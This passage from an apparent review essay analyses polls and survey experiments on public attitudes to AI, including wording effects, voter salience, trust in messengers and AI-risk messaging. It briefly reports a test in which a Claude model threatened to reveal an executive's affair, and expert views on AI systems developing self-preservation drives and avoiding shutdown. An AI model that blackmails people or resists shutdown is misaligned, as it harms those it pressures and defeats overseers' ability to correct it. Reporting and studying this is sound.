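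Evidence from poorer countries is thinner and older. Kelley and colleagues (2021), as summarized by Brauner and colleagues, surveyed more than 10,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. People in the richer countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while those in the developing countries were more enthusiastic. In every country, many people were unsure how AI would affect society. The survey predates ChatGPT, so Nigerians and Indians may no longer be as hopeful. Wang (2025), which Brauner and colleagues also cite, found that differences between individuals matter more than national culture.

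### How wording changes the answers

The October 2025 poll for Yahoo shows how little can be concluded from a single percentage. YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true at some point.

| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
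| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 60% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Since 61 percent and 63 percent add up to 124 percent, at least 24 percent of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too advanced for humans to control. Some may have meant this, because a million copies of a system no smarter than a person could be impossible to control, for example. But many probably hadn't compared their answers.

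One reason is agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever statement the pollster offers. Suppose 20 percent of people call any prediction likely, and the other 80 percent split evenly between a prediction and its opposite. Then 60 percent will call the prediction likely, and 60 percent will call its opposite likely. A newspaper could truthfully report either result as the view of a majority.

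The bias has limits, because people do reject some statements. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, majorities agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes (69.5 percent) and valuable ones (51.7 percent), which can both be true. But only 39.7 percent agreed that it would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't. In Britain, King's College London found that 56 percent agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but only 25 percent agreed with the World Economic Forum's prediction that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaces.

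Two details of the Yahoo question probably raised its figures further. It had no "not sure" option, although 13 percent had chosen that answer to the previous question, about AI's effect on humanity. The first prediction also combined two claims, so anyone who felt sure that AI will continue to improve had a reason to call it likely, whatever they thought about the second claim.

The format of a question also affects the answers. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey about when Americans expect such AI to arrive. Very few thought superhuman AI would never be developed, though respondents generally expected it to take much longer than expert-level AI. That is hard to reconcile with the YouGov poll, in which 61 percent said AI will probably never surpass human intelligence. Pollsters can avoid some of the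 effect of format by making people choose between opposite statements, as in the robot question.

Another check is to give random halves of the sample different wordings. YouGov did this in the Yahoo poll when it asked about President Trump's demolition of the East Wing of the White House. One half also read a quotation in which Trump praised the project, and 26 percent of each half approved. Most people had made up their minds on that subject. Similar tests on AI would show how many people have a view that stays the same when the wording changes.

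Wording matters most in poll questions about extinction. The third poll in the table below is from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, for the online magazine The Argument.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | How concerned they are that a technology will end the human race | 41% concerned |
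| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether it is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The polls in the table differ in their questions and samples, so they don't show that fear of extinction halved in eight months. The first poll covered all adults, and the third covered only registered voters. The second was about any technology, so its figure includes people who are afraid of nuclear weapons.

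The words "likely," "concerned" and "high risk" also set different thresholds. The voter from the first section, who believes there is a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone, should say no if a pollster asks whether extinction is likely. But she may well say yes if asked whether she is concerned. She could also say yes if asked whether the risk is high, since she would never board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. An advocate could therefore count her as alarmed, and a skeptic could count her as calm, while both quote her accurately.

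Some pollsters ask people to compare dangers. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction; 55 percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. The answers show which dangers come to mind first, but not whether people expect extinction, because someone who thinks it almost impossible can still name the least unlikely cause.

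### How much AI matters to voters

Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, Jain asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction and about their two most important issues. Six percent named AI as one of those issues, including about 2 percent who also thought it was likely to drive humanity extinct. The other 4 percent presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs or electricity bills. Another 25 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not name it as a top issue.

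The title of Jain's article attributes this to voters not caring, but the numbers don't establish that. Some of the 27 percent may have called extinction likely without giving it much thought. Others may see nothing a congressional candidate could do about it, or worry more about paying rent. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. That is only one precedent, and AI may affect people more gradually than the court's decision, which changed the law in many states at once.

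A Pew Research Center survey before the midterms seems to show far more interest. Pew asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote, and 44 percent called AI very important, with Democratic voters more likely to do so than Republican voters. AI ranked eleventh, just behind abortion (46 percent) and gun policy (45 percent). The economy ranked first, at 84 percent.

A third figure comes from NBC's exit poll on November 3. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, reported that 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. News outlets described the subject of the question differently. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gave the combined 56 percent as the share moved by "AI and data centers," while CBS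 News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) wrote of "AI data centers." Under any of these descriptions, a voter angry about noise from a nearby data center could answer "crucial" without having any opinion about frontier AI.

Exit polls also have sampling error, like any other poll, but it matters much less here than the differences between the three questions. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explained that exit polls combine interviews before the election with interviews at polling places, and that pollsters later adjust the figures to match the actual result.

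| | The Argument, June | Pew, autumn | NBC exit poll, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Registered voters | Registered voters | People who voted |
| Subject | AI | AI | Data centers, or AI and data centers |
| Answer counted | One of my top two issues | Very important to my vote | Crucial to my vote |
| Issues a person could choose | Two | All 16 | As many as they liked |
| Result | 6% | 44% | 23% |

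The differences between these polls could come from their questions rather than from changes in opinion, so they don't show that AI took off as an issue over the summer and faded before election day. The voter from the first section, who puts grocery prices first and AI about sixth, could give all of these answers without changing her mind. In June she would not name AI, because she had only two choices. In the autumn she might tell Pew that AI is very important, along with the economy, healthcare and several other issues. In November she might call data centers a major factor but not a crucial one, or a crucial one if she had just opened her electricity bill. To find a trend, one of these pollsters would have to ask the same question again.

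Comparing issues within one poll is safer because the same people answered in the same format. According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Just over half said so of data centers. When voters had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but The Free Press Journal noted that voters were more concerned about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

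## Surveys of trust: whom people believe about AI

Most people rely on others' word about where AI is heading. In American polls, people express little trust in what company heads and politicians say about AI, more in what scientists say, and the most in friends and family, few of whom know much about frontier AI. These results only partly support the common claim that AI has few trusted messengers.

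### Trust to tell the truth

The fullest figures come from the *Flash Poll* (2025) by Edelman, a public relations firm. In October 2025, about 1,000 people in each of five countries rated online how much they trusted 13 kinds of people "to tell you the truth about generative AI," meaning AI that produces text, images and the like. The figures are the percentages who chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale, which Edelman counted as trust.

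| | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends and family | 71 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 88 |
| Someone like me | 68 | 68 | 62 | 78 | 87 |
| Scientists or technical experts who study AI | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
| The CEO or leader of my own organization | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| My organization's head of technology | 50 | 51 | 44 | 68 | 82 |
| My coworkers | 47 | 51 | 48 | 59 | 85 |
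| Scientists or technical experts at companies helping to develop AI | 43 | 47 | 47 | 65 | 87 |
| Journalists who cover technology | 40 | 40 | 41 | 55 | 84 |
| Heads of nonprofit organizations | 38 | 40 | 36 | 52 | 80 |
| CEOs | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |
| Online personalities who focus on technology | 27 | 25 | 22 | 40 | 84 |
| Government regulators | 25 | 36 | 33 | 44 | not asked |
| Government leaders | 24 | 28 | 29 | 38 | not asked |

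In the United States, only friends and family, "someone like me" and scientists who study AI are trusted by a majority. In China, at least 80 percent trusted every messenger on the list. Some of that is probably real enthusiasm, since 87 percent of the Chinese respondents also said they trust AI, but people in an authoritarian country may be wary of criticizing anyone in a survey. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Southeast Asians have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical. The claim that trusted messengers are scarce therefore fits the West much better than China or Southeast Asia.

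Edelman asked whom people trust to tell the truth about AI, not who they think understands it. An American who says she trusts her brother may only mean that he has no reason to lie to her. If Edelman had asked about expertise, friends might have ranked well below scientists.

In the United States, scientists who work for AI companies scored 10 points lower on trust than scientists who study AI, but 16 points higher than AI company CEOs. On these figures, a company is more likely to be believed if it sends a researcher such as Olah to speak instead of its chief executive. It is unclear whether listeners would see Dario Amodei, who is both, as a scientist or a chief executive.

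### AI scientists compared with other scientists

People trust scientists more on technology in general than these figures suggest. Across 26 countries, Edelman (2024) found that an average of 74 percent trusted scientists to tell the truth about "new innovations and technologies," and the same share trusted "someone like me." Edelman's explanation, according to Fortune (2024), is that people see both as relatively independent. In the survey on generative AI, scientists ranked below "someone like me" in four of the five countries. The two surveys covered different countries, so this is only a hint that people trust AI scientists less than scientists in other fields.

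Better evidence comes from the University of Pennsylvania. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *APPC ASK 2024 Toplines*, researchers asked everyone on a national panel about scientists in general, and asked half about climate scientists and the other half about AI scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists came last, mainly because people worry that their research has dangerous unintended consequences. The difference makes sense because climate scientists warn about damage that other people cause, while many people may see AI scientists as causing damage themselves.

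*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that Republicans and Democrats see similar risks in AI but differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

### Company heads, parties and clergy

American polls about company heads and politicians cover different questions, from whether people trust them at all to whether they should be in charge. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults in late September, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. TechSpot reported on a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of young adults, and the Los Angeles Times reported on an AP-NORC poll about the parties. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters about oversight.

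| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How much they trust executives at AI companies | 74% little or not at all |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026, ages 18–34 | Whether they trust each of nine tech leaders to act responsibly on AI | At least 65% said no for every leader |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Which party they trust to handle AI | About 40% neither, nearly 20% both equally, the rest split between the two |
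| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |

The Quinnipiac answers may partly reflect that month's news, but one poll can't show whether trust had fallen. Gallup did find that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell in 2026, and most people already had little or none. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) describes similar distrust of technology executives in Europe.

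Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best in the CNBC poll, with 35 percent trusting him and 65 percent distrusting him. Those figures add up to 100, so respondents apparently couldn't say that they didn't know. People who had never heard of Nadella still had to call him trustworthy or not, which probably inflated the distrust. More than two-thirds distrusted Amodei, according to Common Dreams, despite his public warnings about AI. Amodei said that Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over."

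Specialists share some of this suspicion. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) found that 56 percent of computer science professors at top American research universities thought AI company leaders were disingenuous when they called for regulation. The professors' view matters because reporters and legislators ask them what to make of such calls.

The Fox result looks odd next to the others because more voters chose the tech industry than any other overseer. Younger voters leaned that way too, although most young adults in the CNBC poll distrusted every tech leader on the list. They may think only the industry understands the technology, or they may trust politicians even less. Answers also depend on the options offered. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, and 52 percent chose the federal government, 15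 percent chose the states, and 33 percent weren't sure.

People can also want AI regulated without trusting regulators. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet only a quarter of Americans told Edelman that they trust regulators to tell the truth about it. Even so, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 national survey that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support restrictions on AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to.

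Average trust across the whole public understates a party leader's influence. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party said neither was. A politician who only needs to persuade their own side therefore starts with a fairly large receptive audience, even if most of the country distrusts them.

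The nearest evidence on trust in clergy is about general popularity. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, an opinion column, cites an NBC News poll of registered voters in which Pope Leo had a net favorability of +34 and AI −20. Voters who like the pope may still doubt that he knows much about AI, and his popularity may not extend to a local pastor.

### Where people learn about AI

Pollsters ask people whom they trust about AI more often than where they learn about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76 percent of adults had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. The share was 91 percent among heavy users and 53 percent among people who had not used AI in the past month. Using AI may lead people to notice news about it, or the news may lead them to try it.

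Some people, mainly managers, learn about AI by using it at work. Edelman found that 37 percent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least weekly. Across the five countries it surveyed, the average was 63 percent for managers and 25 percent for other employees, so a manager who announces an AI project has often used AI much more than the staff whose jobs it may change.

People don't think frightening news stories about AI matter much to their own attitudes. Edelman asked which of 13 changes would make people more enthusiastic about using generative AI, and hearing fewer media stories about "AI nightmare scenarios" came last in all five countries. In the United States, 38 percent chose it, while 64 percent chose seeing more evidence of a positive impact on the country. People are poor judges of what influences them, so this is weak evidence that the stories have no effect.

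People now also get information from chatbots, presumably including some about AI itself. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51 percent of Americans said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Yet only 21 percent thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

Differences in survey wording may explain most of why the British seem far more trusting than Americans. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who trust information from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at least somewhat ranges from 63 percent for elections to 71 percent for public services. Another 49 percent of Americans said they could trust AI "only some of the time," and adding them to the 21 percent gives 70 percent, about the same as in Britain.

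The British topics also included health, law and climate change, but not AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether AI is dangerous is relying on a product from a company whose leaders she may distrust. She may not connect the product with those leaders, or she may expect more candid answers from it than from them.

### What stated trust cannot show

People may distrust a group but still believe one of its members. Only 27 percent of Americans trusted "CEOs" on generative AI, but 50 percent of employees trusted their own CEO. The same could be true of online personalities, since few people who distrust influencers are thinking of the ones they watch regularly. People might also believe a CEO who seems to speak against his own interest. Researchers can test this with experiments on individual messengers, but not with surveys about groups.

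Trust ratings also don't measure how many people hear each speaker. Suppose 2 percent of Americans hear a scientist's warning and 40 percent hear a company head's reassurance, and that listeners believe them at the rates Edelman found for scientists who study AI (53 percent) and for CEOs (27 percent). The warning then convinces about 1 percent of the public, and the reassurance about 11 percent. The audience figures are invented, but the gap in trust between scientists and CEOs is small enough that a large difference in audience size would outweigh it.

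Each friend reaches only a few people, but nearly everyone has friends. Their influence on opinion about AI depends on whom they heard from, and they may repeat a CEO's claim to someone who would not have believed it from the CEO.

### How far experts agree

About half of Americans trust scientists who study AI, so the main problem may be that these scientists reach too few people or disagree with each other. Two surveys offer evidence on how much they agree.

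*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can deserve researchers' concern and still be overstated.

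Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can always switch off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The first group wanted advanced AI sooner and knew less about safety research. Of all the experts, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

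The evidence is weak for Field's suggestion that some skepticism comes from not knowing such ideas. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed the experts' views. Only about 10 percent of those invited took part, and the sample included roughly ten safety researchers, most from the fellowship program through which Field did the study.

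*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the researchers recorded a consensus only when at least 90 percent of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 percent matched it exactly.

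The experts agreed most on extreme ratings. When the median answer was that a group is "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, 81 percent of the ratings met the standard for agreement, compared with 14 percent when it was "moderately vulnerable." For most risks, the experts also agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high degree of responsibility, and they assigned about as much to governments and regulators.

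The experts remained far apart on how likely a catastrophe is, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing one within five years if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The threshold for a catastrophe was far short of extinction, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

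The experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. When each picked three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, compared with the 12.5 percent each risk would have received if they had picked at random. Someone who hears three of these experts on podcasts could easily hear about three different main dangers.

The panel probably overstates how worried AI experts are as a whole, because some members nominated themselves and members estimated probabilities only for risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Still, even scientists in this concerned group could truthfully tell the public that they broadly agree on who should reduce the risks, though not on how likely disaster is.

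## Experiments on what the message says

Advocates who want to warn the public about AI disagree about which danger to talk about. Some think people need to hear about extinction. Others think such talk puts people off or distracts them from harms that AI already causes.

Polls can't show whether reading about extinction risk makes people worried, because people who were already worried may choose to read more about it. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts. Each group then has roughly the same mix of Republicans, parents and habitual worriers, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts must be the cause. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than 4 or 5 percentage points.

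These experiments exaggerate what a message would do in ordinary life, because the researchers pay every participant to read it. In Zaller's terms, the results mostly reflect how many people accept a message, not how many would receive it.

### Good news and bad news

In May 2024, researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 American adults. Some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read one of similar length on its risks, and a comparison group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The two articles covered the same topics, such as health care, policing and schools. Everyone then rated AI's likely effects on a seven-point scale from negative to positive. The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while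 the article on benefits did not reduce it.

Bad news may be more persuasive than good news, or the second article may have been more vivid. The groups also differed slightly because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to read, so more careless respondents probably remained in it.

Short messages seem to have much less effect. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 58 percent of people who read no message supported developing AI. Support was 59 percent among those who read one positive sentence and 55 percent among those who read a negative one, which said AI could "spell the end of humanity."

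News can also affect trust. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read three short news items, on language, medicine and romance. For half of them the items were about AI, and for the rest they were about other science. People trusted the AI items less in all three areas. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in romance. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average, and a gap of more than one is very large for a survey experiment.)

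But the items differed in more than whether they involved AI. On romance, one group read about chatbots that people date, and the other read about hormones in the brain. Many people who have nothing against AI would still trust a finding about hormones more than a chatbot partner. The medical items, a program that detects cervical cancer and a treatment for ovarian cancer, were more alike, and the gap there was small. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether news of AI advances raises or lowers people's trust in AI.

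### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not style.

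The extinction headlines increased concern about extinction, raising people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, when they should have fallen under the distraction hypothesis. The increase was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second figure could be due to chance.

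One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the result just missed the threshold. They ran the third experiment partly to check the result, and found a rise of 0.11 points, which is small enough to be chance. The margin of error is about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

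This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care much less about present harms. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally, but a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction far above a wave of misinformation.

The experiments didn't test whether one risk displaces another when attention is limited. People rated each risk separately, so they could be worried about both, but a legislator with one free afternoon or a newspaper with one front page has to choose. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, drew this distinction when he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument." *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that distraction hasn't happened among advocacy groups either,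 because those worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work since 2023. This is an informed observer's judgment, which the experiments can't confirm. A reader of the article pointed out that the conclusion may not hold in reverse, since stories about present harms could still make people less worried about extinction.

### Warnings about jobs

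In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested messages about work on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024. Respondents read one of three statements about automation and AI by an imaginary politician, except for a comparison group, which read none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and help for innovation, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. The table gives each statement's effect in percentage points.

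| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Is willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

The pessimistic statement slightly raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene, which was already 64 percent in the comparison group. It didn't make people more willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing, so the paper's subtitle, which says that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential," is true only of those two.

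The petitions were real petitions on Change.org, so this tested action better than most surveys do. About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. The survey's design may explain part of that gap, because people had to wait until the end for the link.

The statements mostly influenced people who initially disagreed with them. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. These results may still fit Zaller's model, because an imaginary politician without a party gives people few cues that a message is unwelcome. The same statement from Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders might have divided readers.

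Telling people that AI will arrive sooner seems to do even less. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Respondents read forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" at various dates from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen or their support for policies such as retraining workers.

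### Extinction, or jobs and children?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the main case against extinction messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that messages about jobs and children have the best chance of moving people to act, and that extinction is the weakest theme. Their reasons are that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

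A parent can much more easily imagine a teenager becoming too attached to a chatbot than a superintelligent system taking over the world. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

They also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last.

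This method measures which messages people prefer, and a preference is weak evidence of persuasion. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 10 people in 100 to call their representative, and a message about extinction would persuade 9. If most people could sense the difference, the extinction message might lose nearly every comparison even though it works almost as well. The ranking could also look the same if neither message persuaded anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't compare the respondents with people who had read no message, or record whether anyone signed or called.

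Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single line about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A badly written line about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way. The abstract says extinction did worst "across all demographics," but among 18- to 24-year-olds it came fourth out of six.

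The paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which have a stake in how people campaign on AI, and they open it by arguing that the public needs to be mobilized. That is a reason to check their methods. But they have no obvious motive to make extinction messages look ineffective, because they write that logical analysis and leading experts support the view that extinction is a danger, and they want policies to reduce it.

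Their psychological argument is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples. They list *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that successfully mobilized people. They explain that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers at the time, who remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This addresses the objection about personal experience but not the one about death. If reminders of death make people turn away, a film about the destruction of American cities should have had that effect too.

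In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read headlines about extinction rated the danger higher, which is evidence against the strong claim that people dismiss such messages. But this is a change in belief, and Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly interested in action.

Messages about jobs face the same gap between belief and action. Jobs did best of the themes in the ranking, but Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs changed what people wanted from politicians without making them more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups suggest a reason. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

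A better test would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs or children, or to read nothing, with several well-written messages on each theme. Researchers would then count how many people in each group signed a petition or called an office, and ask them weeks later how much AI mattered to their vote. Until someone runs that test, advocates have good evidence that most people find jobs and children more compelling, but much weaker evidence that talking about them produces more action.

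### What a comparison group adds

Longer texts about catastrophe can also change people's views, but it is hard to tell by how much without a comparison group. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as if it were human affects people's views. Most of the 815 American participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used phrases such as "how they think," and others used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them." The wording made little or no difference to people's views.

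Another 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and an Anthropic report on a test in which a Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The table gives the average changes on five-point scales.

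| | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

The last row seems to show that reading about catastrophe made people slightly less worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues looked only at the change among the Doomsday readers and called this result inconclusive.

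A better explanation, suggested by the neutral packets, is that the questions about control changed after the reading. The first set included statements that were easy to agree with, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included harder ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers, who ended up more worried than the others. The gap between them and the readers of neutral articles on language models was only about 0.2 points, so it could be partly due to chance.

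The packet covered blackmail and false information as well as extinction, so the results don't show which part changed people's views. Readers were no more likely than before to think AI would replace human workers, which suggests they responded to what they read and didn't just become gloomier about AI in general.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people who attended an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026, with no comparison group. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections as well as drawing out his arguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. In both surveys, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent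 loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The paper reports the answers of the 89 people who completed both.

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one. Of the 15 who said they had known a little about the topic beforehand, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them.

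The audience was unusual, because people who go to a lecture on that book already take the idea seriously. For comparison, AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, and those who found Soares unconvincing may have been less likely to stay for the second survey. Those who stayed had just spent an hour listening to a speaker with a clear view, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

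Even the difference between newcomers and experts is uncertain. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known about the topic beforehand. People who found the talk eye-opening might well have underestimated what they had known, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are. Soares also had an interest in the result, as both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses.

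With a control group, the organizers could have separated the effect of the talk from some of these problems. If more people had wanted to come than the hall could hold, they could have assigned seats by lottery and surveyed everyone, including those who didn't get one. The results show only that many people in one sympathetic audience gave higher estimates after an hour of argument and few gave lower ones.

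An even weaker design is to skip the first survey and ask readers afterward whether a text has made them more concerned. This is cheap, and a campaign group might use it for a pilot study. But readers have to remember how concerned they were before, and the question suggests an answer. A reader who was already very worried about AI, and is just as worried after reading four alarming pages, might answer "yes, more concerned" because that is the closest option on the form to saying she agrees with them. Even if 60 percent of readers gave that answer, the text might not have made anyone more concerned. A before-and-after survey would at least show that her level of concern hadn't changed, since she would give the same answer twice.

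### How long the effects last

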